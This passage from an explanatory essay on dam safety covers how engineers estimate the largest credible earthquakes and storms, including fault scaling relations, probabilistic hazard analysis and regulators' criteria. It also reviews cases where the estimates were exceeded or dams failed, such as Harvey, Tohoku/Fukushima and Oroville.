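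3 × 10¹⁰ × (60,000 × 15,000) × 2 = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ newton-metres

and the magnitude is 7.1. Now suppose that the break runs on into a neighbouring segment of the same size. The area doubles. Longer breaks also tend to slip farther, so let the slip double as well, to 4 m. The moment is then four times as large and the magnitude is 7.5. If the slip stayed at 2 m, the magnitude would be 7.3.

The MCE for this fault therefore depends on whether the boundary between the segments would stop a rupture. Geologists look at gaps and bends in the fault and at the dates of earlier breaks on either side. The dates are often inconclusive, because two segments that seem to have broken at the same time may have broken together or a few decades apart. Some analysts have instead used a rule of thumb, mentioned by the National Academies, that three-quarters of a fault's length can slip at once. In the example, that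 means 90 km and, with 3 m of slip, a magnitude of 7.3. But nothing in the mechanics of faults prevents the last quarter from slipping too, and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake broke far more of its fault than Japanese planners had allowed for.

As with rain, physics constrains some of the factors in the calculation, and the rest have to come from the record. Rigidity varies little. *Glossary of earthquake terms*, an archived USGS page, gives 32 billion pascals for the crust and 75 billion for the mantle below it. Depth is limited because deeper rock is hot enough to deform without breaking, and in California most earthquakes occur in the top 16 km. The possible length depends on mapping and on judgment about segments, and analysts take the slip from past earthquakes. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, doubling the slip adds only 0.2 to the magnitude, though it still doubles the moment.

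The same formula gives rough limits for whole fault systems. USGS calculates that if the entire San Andreas Fault, about 1,400 km long, slipped 10 m on average, the magnitude would be 8.47. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. A magnitude 10 earthquake would need about 14,000 km of fault to slip 30 m. That length is more than a third of the combined length of the world's subduction zones (where one plate slides under another) and the structures next to them.

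USGS's *Can megaquakes really happen* states that earthquakes of magnitude 10 or more cannot happen, while its *Earthquakes, Megaquakes, and Movies* calls them theoretically possible but very unlikely. Both pages give the same reason, that no known fault is long enough. That reason better supports the weaker wording, because it depends on which faults geologists have found and on how many could break together. Either way, the argument is good enough to rule out magnitude 10, but it doesn't help a dam engineer who has to choose between 7.1 and 7.5.

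### Relations fitted to past earthquakes

The largest earthquake a fault can produce has rarely happened within recorded history, and analysts seldom know in advance how far the fault will slip, so most of them estimate magnitude directly from the length or area of the rupture. The best-known relations between magnitude and rupture size come from Wells and Coppersmith (1994), in *New Empirical Relationships among Magnitude, Rupture Length, Rupture Width, Rupture Area*. They compiled data on 421 earthquakes around the world, kept the 244 with reliable measurements, and fitted straight lines to magnitude against the logarithm of each dimension.

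*Subsurface rupture length derived earthquake magnitude estimates*, a table that rounds their results, pairs a 60 km rupture with magnitude 7.0 and a 250 km rupture with magnitude 8.0. Interpolating gives about 7.5 for 120 km, so the relation agrees well with the two calculations above and with the assumption that slip doubles when length doubles.

The fitted line gives only the average magnitude for a rupture of a given length. Roughly half of all 60 km ruptures should exceed it, so an MCE read off the line is smaller than the largest earthquake such a rupture can produce. Wells and Coppersmith report a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.35 magnitude units for fits to length and area. Adding one standard deviation of 0.3 would raise the estimate from 7.0 to 7.3, which corresponds to 2.8 times the seismic moment.

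Errors in rupture length also matter. Wells and Coppersmith found that the rupture at the surface is generally only 75 percent as long as the rupture at depth. If a geologist finds a 45 km surface trace from a prehistoric earthquake, the rupture at depth may therefore have been 60 km long. Slip at depth also tends to exceed the average slip at the surface. For the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, their catalogue lists a rupture 432 km long and 12 km deep, with 3.3 m of average surface slip. With a rigidity of 30 billion pascals, these figures give a magnitude of 7.7 in the moment formula, but the catalogue lists 7.9.

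Later researchers found that a single line does not fit all earthquakes. Hanks and Bakun (2002), in *A Bilinear Source-Scaling Model for M–log A Observations of Continental Earthquakes*, noted that most of the 1994 rupture-area data come from earthquakes below about magnitude 7, and fitted a steeper line to the larger ones. The Institute of Geological & Nuclear Sciences' *Evaluation of Wells and Coppersmith (1994) Earthquake and Fault Relationships* warned that the 1994 relations might lead analysts to underestimate the hazard from large earthquakes in New Zealand.

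Thingbaijam, Mai and Goda (2017), in *New Empirical Earthquake-Source Scaling Laws*, used 253 models of how slip was distributed in 133 earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 to 9.2. Wells and Coppersmith had left out subduction zones and found that the style of faulting mostly made no significant difference. Thingbaijam and colleagues included these zones and found that ruptures there are much wider than elsewhere, so a rupture of a given length produces a larger earthquake. Their relation, as the hazard program OpenQuake implements it, gives a length of about 680 km for a magnitude 9 subduction earthquake, while the table based on the 1994 relation gives 1,265 km. An analyst who applied the older relation to a 680 km subduction rupture, outside its intended range, would get a magnitude of about 8.6 and underestimate the seismic moment by a factor of four.

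### Shaking at the dam

The next step is to predict the shaking from the magnitude, the distance and the type of ground. Analysts use equations fitted to recordings of past earthquakes, which give a median and a spread:

ln Y = ln (median) + ε × σ

Y is a measure of shaking, such as peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of Y, and ε is the number of standard deviations by which a recording lies above or below the median.

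Instruments near the fault in the 2004 Parkfield earthquake recorded peak accelerations from below 0.1 g to above 1.3 g, according to *Deterministic and Probabilistic Assessments*, a set of slides by Abrahamson, a seismologist at the Californian utility PG&E. Differences in distance and in the ground explain some of this spread, and the equations treat the rest as random.

For a σ of 0.6 and a median of 0.20 g, the equation gives these values:

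| Level | Multiple of the median | Peak acceleration | Chance of exceedance if the earthquake occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (ε = 0) | 1.0 | 0.20 g | 50% |
| 84th percentile (ε = 1) | 1.8 | 0.36 g | 16% |
| ε = 2 | 3.3 | 0.66 g | 2.3% |
| ε = 3 | 6.0 | 1.21 g | 0.13% |

The bell curve behind these figures has no upper end, so there is no largest value. Designers choose the median or the 84th percentile, and Abrahamson writes that they do so "by tradition". He argues that the worst case is too unlikely to design for, because the largest earthquake is already rare and would also have to cause the most violent shaking it could. The Weather Bureau used nearly the same argument when it refused to set every factor in a storm to its maximum.

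At Çetin, the three equations that Yıldız and Güner used gave median ground accelerations of 0.17 to 0.19 g, averaging 0.18 g. The average at the 84th percentile was 0.31 g, which they recommended as the design value. They acknowledge that this is not the true maximum, since the equations give a 16 percent chance of stronger shaking in that earthquake.

Some regulators make the percentile depend on how active the fault is. *A Comparison of Return Periods of Design Ground Motions for Dams* (Lee, Gillette and Gutierrez, 2025) describes the rule used by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses many American hydroelectric dams. Analysts use the median for faults that slip 0.3 mm a year or less, the 84th percentile for those that slip 0.9 mm a year or more, and a level in between for the others.

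For a fault that slips 2 m in each earthquake, this deterministic rule comes close to fixing the probability that shaking exceeds the design level. If the fault slips 0.3 mm a year on average, it breaks about every 6,700 years. Half of those earthquakes produce shaking above the median, so the design shaking has a return period of about 13,000 years. At 0.9 mm a year, the fault breaks about every 2,200 years, but only 16 percent of the earthquakes produce shaking above the 84th percentile, so the return period is about 14,000 years.

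Near very active faults, shaking can exceed the estimate for the maximum credible earthquake (MCE) relatively often, because that estimate goes no higher than the 84th percentile. The National Academies put the average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more on the southern San Andreas at about 150 years. Close to the fault, shaking above the 84th percentile would then occur about once in 950 years. FEMA accepts this, noting that probabilistic estimates often exceed the load from the MCE near faults such as the San Andreas.

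Which earthquake is worst for a dam depends on what might fail. A moderate earthquake nearby produces sharp, rapid shaking, which may be the greatest danger to the piers of a spillway. A larger one far away may have weaker peak shaking but last much longer, and so be more likely to liquefy the soil in or under an earth dam. FEMA therefore advises analysts to check long earthquakes as well as strong ones, and a dam can have several controlling MCEs.

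### Adding up every earthquake

Once designers accept less than the worst shaking, the largest earthquake on the nearest fault is no longer the only one that matters. Smaller or more distant earthquakes can also exceed the design level if their shaking is unusually strong for their size. Abrahamson gives an example with three ways to exceed 0.35 g at one site:

| Earthquake | Rate of the earthquake | Chance that it exceeds 0.35 g | Combined rate |
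|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 6.5 at 10 km | 1 in 5,000 years | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Magnitude 5.5 at 10 km | 1 in 500 years | 0.07 | 1 in 7,000 years |
| Magnitude 7.0 at 20 km | 1 in 600 years | 0.12 | 1 in 5,000 years |

Adding the three rates gives a return period of about 2,300 years for exceeding 0.35 g. A designer who considered only the magnitude 6.5 earthquake would put it at 10,000 years.

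Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which the engineer Allin Cornell set out in 1968, carries this addition through for every source, magnitude and distance:

λ(y) = Σ Nᵢ ∫∫ P(Y > y | m, r) fᵢ(m, r) dm dr

The sum runs over the sources. Nᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes above some minimum magnitude on source i, fᵢ(m, r) describes how they are spread over magnitudes m and distances r, and P(Y > y | m, r) is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than y. The last term comes from the same ground-motion equations that the deterministic method uses. λ(y) is the yearly rate of exceeding y. At the small rates that matter for dams, it nearly equals the annual exceedance probability (AEP). Analysts repeat the calculation for many values of y and plot the results as a hazard curve.

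To spread the earthquakes over magnitudes, analysts commonly use the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, and analysts fit a and b to the local record. For one of the source areas around Çetin, b was 0.88, so earthquakes became 7.6 times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

The law itself has no upper limit, and analysts cut it off at a maximum magnitude, m₁. With a minimum magnitude of m₀, the truncated law is

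N(m) = N(m₀) × [10^(−b(m − m₀)) − 10^(−b(m₁ − m₀))] / [1 − 10^(−b(m₁ − m₀))]

In the same source area, the minimum magnitude was 4.0 and the maximum 7.0. The cutoff excludes the roughly 1 in 440 earthquakes that would otherwise have been larger than 7.0. The analyst therefore still has to estimate the largest earthquake for each source, making the same judgments about faults and segments as in the deterministic method.

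Analysts often calculate how frequently a mapped fault breaks from how fast its sides move past each other. A fault that moves 1 mm a year and slips 2 m in each earthquake must break about every 2,000 years. If the analyst decides that two segments break together and slip 4 m, the interval becomes 4,000 years. A larger maximum earthquake therefore means fewer earthquakes, so it does not always raise the hazard at a given site.

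The probabilistic estimates for Çetin depend heavily on the scatter in the shaking. Yıldız and Güner obtained 0.29 g for a return period of 2,475 years and 0.41 g for 10,000 years. The 10,000-year value fell to 0.22 g when they used only the median shaking of each earthquake, and was close to the deterministic 0.31 g when they kept the scatter but cut it off at two standard deviations.

Yıldız and Güner preferred the deterministic value, partly because of which earthquakes contributed to the 0.41 g. Analysts can break a hazard curve down into the earthquakes that contribute most to it, and at 10,000 years the main contributors here were fairly small ones right at the dam whose shaking was far above the median. Yıldız and Güner thought this gave the tail of the distribution too much influence. Their doubt is reasonable, but the tail matters at long return periods because designers want to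 know about rare shaking. A cutoff at two standard deviations is also no better founded than the 84th percentile. If the tail is kept, the 0.31 g they chose has a return period of roughly 3,000 years, by interpolation.

Rates are also harder to estimate than maxima in some places. In 1962 the reservoir behind Koyna Dam in India began to fill, in a region the national map placed in its lowest seismic zone. Small earthquakes began the next year, and in December 1967 one of magnitude 6.5 struck within 3 km of the dam and cracked it. An estimate based on the earlier rate of earthquakes would have been wrong. FEMA's guidelines use the same MCE with or without a reservoir, because filling one can make earthquakes more frequent but does not create damaging ones where none could occur.

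The calculation also usually assumes that earthquakes occur independently at a constant average rate. The National Academies doubted this assumption for large earthquakes, since a great earthquake relieves most of the strain that would cause the next one. They also warned that the uncertainty grows sharply for annual probabilities below about 1 in 1,000, because the American earthquake record covers only a few hundred years.

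Analysts represent their uncertainty by running the calculation with several competing models and weighting the results. Abrahamson points out that a region few people have studied has few published models, so its hazard can appear less uncertain than that of a well-studied region. Ranges computed from expert opinion about the probable maximum precipitation have the same problem. The two schools disagree mainly about how far to trust such results at very small probabilities, and the dispute became acute at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada.

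### What agencies require

Lee and colleagues compared the criteria of 13 bodies, ten of which deal with dams. They found that most of those ten still use the MCE, usually at the 84th percentile for dams whose failure would do great harm and at the median for dams whose failure would do little. Most also use probabilistic analysis, either as an alternative or as a check. The table gives the main requirements of eight of them for the dams whose failure would do the most harm.

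| Body | Method | Level of shaking |
|---|---|---|
| International Commission on Large Dams | Either | 84th percentile of the MCE, or the 10,000-year level |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Deterministic, with probabilistic analysis as a supplement | Median to 84th percentile, depending on slip rate |
| California Division of Safety of Dams | Deterministic, with the percentile informed by return period | Normally no higher than the 84th percentile |
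| US Army Corps of Engineers | Both | The greater of the two results |
| Australian National Committee on Large Dams | Both, though it prefers a full risk analysis | The greater of the two results |
| New Zealand Society on Large Dams | Either | 84th percentile of the MCE, or at most the 10,000-year level |
| India's Central Water Commission | Probabilistic | The 10,000-year level |
| US Bureau of Reclamation | Probabilistic | No fixed level |

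The choice of method depends partly on the geology. The international commission considers the deterministic method more suitable where earthquakes are fairly frequent and come from well-identified faults, as they do near plate boundaries. Canadian practice is mainly probabilistic because most of the country's active regions have no clear link to known faults. California's dam regulator works from the MCE but considers return periods when it picks a percentile. Near a very active fault, it may require the 84th percentile because anything lower would recur within 1,000 years. In the quieter Sierra Nevada, it may accept the median or the 67th percentile, which can have a return period of 5,000 years or more. It also sets a minimum peak acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g for quiet areas, in case they contain undiscovered faults.

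A return period of about 10,000 years is the usual upper limit for dams, unless the agency uses a full risk analysis. Lee and colleagues compare this with about 1,000 years for bridges and 10,000 to 100,000 years for nuclear plants. American nuclear regulators start from the 10,000-year shaking and increase it where shaking grows quickly with return period. They add about 4 percent if the 100,000-year shaking is twice as strong as the 10,000-year shaking, and about 44 percent if it is three times as strong. They aim to keep the yearly chance that the plant begins to deform significantly and permanently to 1 in 100,000.

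The Bureau of Reclamation has moved furthest from using the MCE. It owns 484 dams and has relied on probabilistic analysis since the 1990s. Its engineers estimate how likely each level of shaking is, how likely the dam is to fail at that level, and how many people a failure would kill. They cannot get the first estimate from a single maximum earthquake. The Bureau also does not set a standard return period, because the acceptable load depends on the dam and on who lives below it. For one earth dam in California, its engineers recently had to design for shaking with a return period of about 20,000 years to make the risk acceptable.

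## How the estimates have been exceeded

Storms and earthquakes have exceeded official estimates of the largest credible event several times in the past half-century. Most of these events did little damage to the structures concerned, while some of the deadliest American dam failures happened in floods well below the estimate. Exceedances, which are evidence about the estimates, have rarely coincided with failures, which are evidence about the structures.

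### Eastern storms and the 1978 values

Hydrometeorological Report 51, a 1978 federal study, is still the usual source of estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for the eastern United States. In *PMPs Never Happen*, Harrison compared the country's heaviest rainfalls with those estimates. The 12-hour record, from the Smethport storm of 1942, was 34.5 inches (876 mm), or 119 percent of the PMP. The next four heaviest 12-hour rainfalls reached 74 to 86 percent.

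The figure of 119 percent is too high because it compares rain at a single point with an average over ten square miles. The heaviest point in a storm always gets more rain than its surroundings. The 1978 report gives no values for smaller areas, but it states that they would be higher.

Most of these storms also cannot be used to test the 1978 values, because they were already in the Weather Service's catalogue when it drew the curves. A fair test requires a later storm, such as the one that struck Madison County, Virginia, in June 1995. Its 12-hour rainfall was less than 90 percent of the 1978 value.

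The percentage of the PMP that a storm reaches also depends on the area and duration chosen. In June 1972 the remnants of Hurricane Agnes brought 80 percent of the PMP over 20,000 square miles in 72 hours, but only 30 percent over ten square miles in six hours. Agnes caused record floods on more Pennsylvania streams than any other storm, but would have seemed unremarkable if judged only by its rainfall over small areas. Two thunderstorms over the Black Hills of South Dakota that same month showed the opposite pattern. *Extreme floods do occur*, an article for dam owners and engineers, reports that federal meteorologists put their rain at about 90 percent of the PMP for six hours and ten square miles. The flood killed an estimated 238 people and destroyed Canyon Lake Dam.

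Harrison points out that three of the five heaviest 12-hour rainfalls struck Pennsylvania and Virginia, although the 1978 values decline steadily towards the north, largely because the air holds less moisture there. In those two states, steep slopes lift the air and weather fronts tend to stall. The 1978 report had marked the Appalachians, and a strip along the western edge of its map, as places where its values might be too low because nobody had studied the terrain in detail. The map's treatment of moisture, which physics constrains, was therefore better founded than its treatment of the slopes and stalled fronts that seem to have made these storms exceptional.

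### Hurricane Harvey

In August 2017 Hurricane Harvey stalled over the Texas coast and dropped more than 60 inches (1,500 mm) of rain in five days where the rain was heaviest. *Hurricane Harvey highlights* (Kao, DeNeale and Watson, 2019) compares the federal rainfall analysis, which combines radar and gauges, with the 1978 estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for 72 hours. The storm's average rainfall exceeded the PMP over 5,000 square miles (805 mm against 780 mm) and over 10,000 square miles (686 mm against 673 mm).

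These excesses are only 3 and 2 percent, and errors in measuring the rain could account for them. But they are stronger evidence against the 1978 values than their size suggests, because the PMP is supposed to cover a storm with both the most moisture possible and the most violent winds. A real storm would probably fall short on at least one.

Texas had a newer estimate of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), completed in 2016 by the consultants Applied Weather Associates. *Hurricane Harvey* (2018), by Kappel and Hultstrand, who had both worked on the estimate, tested it against the storm. They first scaled Harvey up for moisture, as they would any storm in the catalogue. The factor was only 1.02 in their text and 1.04 in their table, because the air was already almost as moist as they thought it could get. Over 20,000 square miles, the scaled storm exceeded the new PMP by 0.6 percent for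 96 hours and by 4.4 percent for 120 hours, the only two cases in which it did so. Without the scaling, the rainfall would have been just under the PMP at 96 hours and between 0.4 and 2.4 percent over it at 120, depending on which factor is right.

Kappel and Hultstrand conclude that Harvey confirmed their study. That is fair for most areas and durations, and few PMP studies have faced such a test within a year. But they had estimated a separate PMP for each type of storm, and Harvey was significantly larger than their values for tropical storms. The overall PMP is the highest of these, and it mostly held because the values for other types of storm were higher.

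Before Harvey, the catalogue contained no Gulf storm that was both as large and as persistent. The most similar earlier Texas storms, in 1979 and 2001, had each lasted little more than a day. The 1978 report gave no estimates beyond 72 hours, and Harvey was most extreme over longer durations. Harvey may not have been the worst storm possible there. The National Academies cite a study estimating that its largest rainfall totals would have been much higher if it had moved as slowly as earlier forecasts suggested.

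### Ida and the storms of 2025

In 2021 the remnants of Hurricane Ida reached the north-eastern United States. *Strange Storms* (Smith, Baeck and colleagues, 2023) describes how clusters of supercells (thunderstorms with a rotating updraft) produced unprecedented rain over short periods. As much as 193 mm fell in three hours in New Jersey, a third more than the official 1,000-year depth, and floods killed 51 people in the region. The peak flow on the Elizabeth River was more than three times the next highest in a century of records.

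The National Academies classify Ida's rain as being of PMP magnitude for durations under four hours. The storm matters more for how it became so severe than for how far it may have exceeded the estimate. Its air was about as moist as that of five earlier tropical storms that had flooded the same region, including Agnes, but it had far more energy available to drive updrafts. A balloon sounding showed over 1,100 joules per kilogram, against less than 200 in computer reconstructions of the other five. The figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Scaling up the moisture in Agnes would not have produced a storm like Ida. Many meteorologists had also discounted supercells as a source of extreme rain, because they move fast and turn relatively little of their vapour into rain.

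More recent storms have been extreme by a lower standard. The National Weather Service's *Exceedance Probability Analysis for Selected Storm Events* covers storms whose rain had an annual exceedance probability of 1 in 500 or less over a large area. For 2025 it lists storms in the middle Mississippi Valley in April, the Texas Hill Country in July and Milwaukee in August. It compares them with rainfall frequencies, not the PMP, so being listed does not show that a storm came near the maximum.

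### Tohoku and the Fukushima tsunami

Before 2011, the Japanese government's earthquake research committee had divided the subduction zone off north-eastern Japan into segments and estimated a magnitude for each from its past earthquakes. It expected about 7.5 off Miyagi, or 8.0 if the neighbouring segment broke too, and 7.4 off Fukushima. Its highest estimate for any part of the trench was 8.2. On 11 March 2011, several segments broke together over a length of nearly 500 km, in an earthquake of magnitude 9.0, which released about 16 times as much energy as one of 8.2.

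The committee had treated the boundaries between segments as barriers because they had stopped the earthquakes of the past few centuries. The estimate for the 60 km fault in the previous section depended on the same judgment, though this fault was much larger. But geologists had found sand that a tsunami carried several kilometres inland in 869, and some had begun to argue that the trench could produce larger earthquakes than the written record showed.

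TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, first designed the plant for a largest tsunami of 3.1 m, the height that the Chilean tsunami of 1960 had reached at a nearby port. It raised this estimate to 5.7 m in 2002 and to 6.1 m in 2009. The 2011 tsunami rose to about 14 or 15 m, higher than the ground around the four worst-hit reactors, which was 10 m above the sea.

TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave of that size in 2008, when they took the source of a tsunami that devastated the coast farther north in 1896, placed it off Fukushima, and obtained a height of 15.7 m. This was in effect storm transposition, and it gave almost the right height even though the assumed earthquake was much smaller than the one that occurred. The company regarded the scenario as speculative and asked for further study instead of building defences. At Onagawa, a plant closer to the epicentre,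 the builders at first expected a tsunami of only about 3 m but put the plant nearly 15 m above the sea. The wave there reached about 13 m, and the reactors shut down safely.

The height of the wave only partly explains the failure at Fukushima. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami then disabled 12 of its 13 emergency diesel generators. If each generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that a given twelve would all fail would be 1 in 10²⁴. But most of them stood in low-lying rooms or needed cooling from pumps on the shore, so one flood could stop them all.

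### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and North Anna

Earthquake shaking has exceeded design values by larger ratios than rain has, but has done less damage. In July 2007 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck close to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity. Instruments at the base of one reactor building recorded 0.69 g, while the design allowed for 0.28 g. TEPCO, which also runs this plant, had underestimated the length of an offshore fault nearby. Irregular rock layers beneath the site also focused the seismic waves, so shaking differed greatly from one end of the plant to the other.

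In August 2011 a magnitude 5.8 earthquake struck about 18 km from the North Anna nuclear plant in Virginia. Structures on rock were designed for a ground acceleration of 0.12 g, but instruments recorded about 0.26 g. The plant's designers had relied on the region's historical earthquakes, the most important of which dated from 1875. The fault that broke was unmapped, as is common east of the Rocky Mountains.

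The reactors running at both plants shut down safely. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had a transformer fire and a small leak of radioactive water, and at North Anna some of the heavy casks that hold spent fuel slid a few centimetres. Engineers had built in margins at several stages, for example by assuming that materials were weaker than they were. The strong shaking at North Anna also lasted only a few seconds, and peak acceleration is a poor guide to the damage from such a short earthquake. The margins protected the plants, but they do not make the estimates more accurate. An engineer who had known the right value might have wanted the same margins on top of it.

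### How the estimates themselves have moved

Analysts have revised PMP values far more often than storms have exceeded them. The National Academies give the following changes between successive studies:

| Region | Studies compared | Change in PMP |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern United States | 1947 and 1978 | +10 to +30% |
| Rocky Mountains, high elevations | Two federal reports of the 1980s | −10 to more than −40% |
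| Colorado and New Mexico, zone averages | 1988 and 2018 | −62 to +27% |
| Pacific Northwest, 47 basins | 1966 and 1994 | −63 to +98% |
| California, 38 basins | 1961 and 1999 | −32 to +53% |

The National Academies summarise the changes for the Pacific Northwest as up to 63 percent in either direction, but their detailed figures include a 98 percent rise for one hour of rain in December. The average changes were much smaller, ranging from 0 to 10 percent across the 38 Californian basins, depending on the duration, and from −28 to +16 percent in the Pacific Northwest. An agency responsible for a whole region could therefore regard the old and new studies as broadly in agreement, even though the design storm for one dam had nearly doubled.

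Climate cannot have changed enough between these studies to explain such differences. If a basin has a fixed greatest possible rainfall, and two competent teams' estimates of it differ by a factor of two, at least one estimate is badly wrong. In this respect the revisions are better evidence about the accuracy of the estimates than the exceedances are, because nobody has to wait thousands of years for a revision. But two teams that use the same catalogue and assumptions can agree and both be too low, so small revisions would not have shown that the estimates were right.

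Eastern estimates rose as the catalogue grew, as expected if the early catalogue lacked the worst storms. Many recent state studies have lowered them again, mainly by narrowing the region where storms such as Smethport are considered possible. No new atmospheric measurements made these reductions necessary. Many of them came in the same period as the 2017 storm in Texas and the 2021 storm in New Jersey.

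### Failures below the bound

On the night of 19 July 1977, a line of thunderstorms passed repeatedly over Johnstown, Pennsylvania. Coughenour, Coleman and Taylor (2022), in *In the shadow of the dam*, put the rain at less than 40 percent of the 12-hour probable maximum precipitation (PMP). Seven small earth dams failed, and the failure of one, Laurel Run, caused 40 of the 84 deaths in the region.

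The city had relied on a different bound, the flood of 1936. After that flood, the Army Corps of Engineers widened and deepened the river channels to carry a repeat of it, which on the Little Conemaugh River meant 815 cubic metres a second. Downtown Johnstown then stayed dry for 34 years, and some residents called it the "Flood Free City". The flow in 1977 was about 1,130 cubic metres a second, 39 percent more than the channel was designed to carry. Coughenour and colleagues calculate that the city would have had a similar flood five years earlier if Agnes had passed slightly farther west. The long dry period was due partly to the channels and partly to luck, and residents could not easily tell how much each had contributed.

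Johnstown had already suffered the deadliest dam failure in American history in 1889, when the South Fork Dam gave way and more than 2,200 people died. That storm brought less rain than the one in 1977. According to Coughenour and colleagues, the fishing club that owned the dam had lowered its crest by at least a metre and removed the drainage pipes at its base, which halved the flow it could safely pass. They believe the dam would have survived at its original height, but engineers who investigated at the time concluded that it would have failed anyway. If Coughenour and colleagues are right, even a perfect estimate of the largest storm would not have saved the town unless someone had also checked the owners' changes to the dam.

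NOAA's *Historical Extreme Precipitation Events*, a list of storms that the federal weather agency compiled to help modernize the PMP, includes the near-failure in February 2017 of California's Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States. A large hole opened in the dam's main spillway at a flow of about 1,500 cubic metres a second, a third of what the spillway had carried in 1997. The operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose until water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The emergency spillway had a concrete lip with only hillside below it. A flow of about 350 cubic metres a second, a small fraction of what this spillway was supposed to pass in the probable maximum flood, eroded the hillside so fast that the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

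An independent team of engineers later traced the damage to cracked concrete, poor drainage and weathered rock that the builders had thought was sound. Inspectors had visited the dam regularly for decades without recognising the danger. The spillway's success in 1997 was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because a concrete slab can deteriorate between floods. On paper, the spillways could handle a flood many times greater, provided they stayed intact.

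Harvey was the opposite case. Texas regulators contacted the owners of 340 dams in the storm's path and learned that no high-hazard dam had failed and only one had any damage. Four other dams failed, all of which the legislature had exempted from state safety rules. Kappel and Hultstrand credit good design and practice "as well as luck". Part of the luck was that Harvey's rain was most extreme over thousands of square miles and several days. Many owners of small dams said that a few hours of intense rain in April 2016 had threatened their dams more.

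### Sorting the cases by cause

The table groups the main cases by the assumption that contributed most to each exceedance or failure. Several cases had more than one cause, so the grouping is partly a matter of judgment.

| Case | Estimate or design value | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short or biased record** | | | |
| Harvey, 72 hours over 5,000 square miles | 780 mm | 805 mm | The catalogue included a storm about as strong and slow as any to come |
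| Johnstown river channels, 1977 | 815 m³/s | About 1,130 m³/s | The 1936 flood was large enough to design for |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2007 | 0.28 g | 0.69 g | Surveys had found the full length of the nearby fault |
| North Anna, 2011 | 0.12 g | 0.26 g | Past earthquakes showed how strong the next could be |
| **Assumed barrier** | | | |
| Tohoku, 2011 | Magnitude 8.2 at most | Magnitude 9.0 | Segment boundaries would stop the rupture |
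| Fukushima tsunami, 2011 | 6.1 m | 14 to 15 m | No great tsunami would start off Fukushima |
| **Linked factors treated as independent** | | | |
| Ida, rain under four hours | PMP | About the PMP | The strength of a storm does not depend on its air |
| Fukushima generators, 2011 | 13 generators | 12 disabled | Generators fail separately |
| **Changing conditions** | | | |
| South Fork Dam, 1889 | Original height and pipes | Failed after alterations | The dam was still as its builders left it |
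| **Failure under a smaller load** | | | |
| Johnstown dams, 1977 | 12-hour PMP | Seven failed at under 40% | Small dams could pass a large storm |
| Oroville, 2017 | Probable maximum flood | Damage at a small fraction of it | The spillways would stay intact |

A short record contributed to nearly every exceedance, including several that the table lists under another heading. Japan's segment boundaries looked like barriers because the written record was too short to include an earthquake that crossed them. Analysts also assume barriers and independence when they extend a short record, so a gap in the record and a mistaken assumption tend to reinforce each other.

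The case against assumed barriers is weaker for storms than for earthquakes. No one has proved that the Appalachians stop great storms, which is a reason to doubt that barrier, but a storm that crossed them would be stronger evidence.

Climate change is the hardest cause to link to a single event. Kao and colleagues found that the yearly peaks of atmospheric moisture and dew point along the Gulf Coast have risen significantly since 1949. A few percent more moisture would be enough to explain why Harvey exceeded the 1978 values, but the trend alone does not show that this was the cause. The World Meteorological Organization's 1986 manual had advised analysts to leave out climate trends, on the grounds that their influence was small compared with the other uncertainties. Given revisions of 50 percent or more, that comparison was reasonable. But unlike the other errors, which can go in either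 direction, rising moisture biases every later estimate low.

### What the small number of exceedances can show

Defenders of the PMP reply that a handful of exceedances is very few for a country with thousands of large dams and a century of storms. A 1994 National Academies review, which the later committee quotes, acknowledged flaws in the method but found "no compelling argument for making immediate widespread changes", partly because nobody had a clearly better alternative. Harrison adds that such storms do happen, and that a PMP storm is improbable mainly because it has to strike one particular basin and match that basin's size.

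The reply that exceedances are few works only if the PMP is a depth that rain will very rarely exceed, in which case a few exceedances across a continent are expected. Anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the PMP is a maximum. If the PMP is the most rain that is physically possible, one well-measured storm above it proves the estimate wrong for that place, however many dams stayed safe elsewhere. Kappel and Hultstrand use both meanings in the same article, defining the PMP as a theoretical upper limit and then giving it a yearly probability of one in a million or less.

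Even then, the count is less informative than it looks, because neighbouring dams share storms, as the 340 in Harvey's path did. Suppose that all 16,564 high-hazard dams in the United States had stood for 50 years, or about 828,000 dam-years, and that rain had never exceeded the PMP at any of them. If every dam-year were an independent trial, the true AEP would be below about 1 in 276,000, with 95 percent confidence. If the country instead behaved like 200 independent regions, the same 50 years would amount to only 10,000 trials, and the upper limit would be about 1 in 3,300.

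Direct estimates do not narrow this much. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the National Academies report an average estimate of about 1 in 21,000 for the annual chance that rain exceeds the PMP, with an uncertainty that spans nearly a factor of a thousand. If that average held for every high-hazard dam, rain would exceed the PMP at about 39 of them in 50 years. A single storm the size of Harvey could cause all 39, so decades without an exceedance would not be surprising. Exceedances may also go unnoticed, because few small basins have enough gauges to show that the rain passed a limit, and nobody has much reason to check when the dam survives.

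Nuclear plants allow a better count because their on-site instruments record earthquakes whether or not they do damage. In 2014 a Japanese district court ruled against restarting two reactors at Ohi. The ruling, which a higher court later overturned, listed five occasions since 2005 on which shaking had exceeded the design value at a nuclear plant. Japan has 17 such sites. If the annual probability of exceeding the design value had been 1 in 10,000 at each, the expected number of exceedances in ten years would have been 0.017. The five are not independent, since two of them came from the Tohoku earthquake, and some exceeded the design value only at certain frequencies of shaking. But four separate earthquakes in a decade are still far too many for chance to explain, so the annual probability for at least some of those design values must have been much higher than 1 in 10,000.

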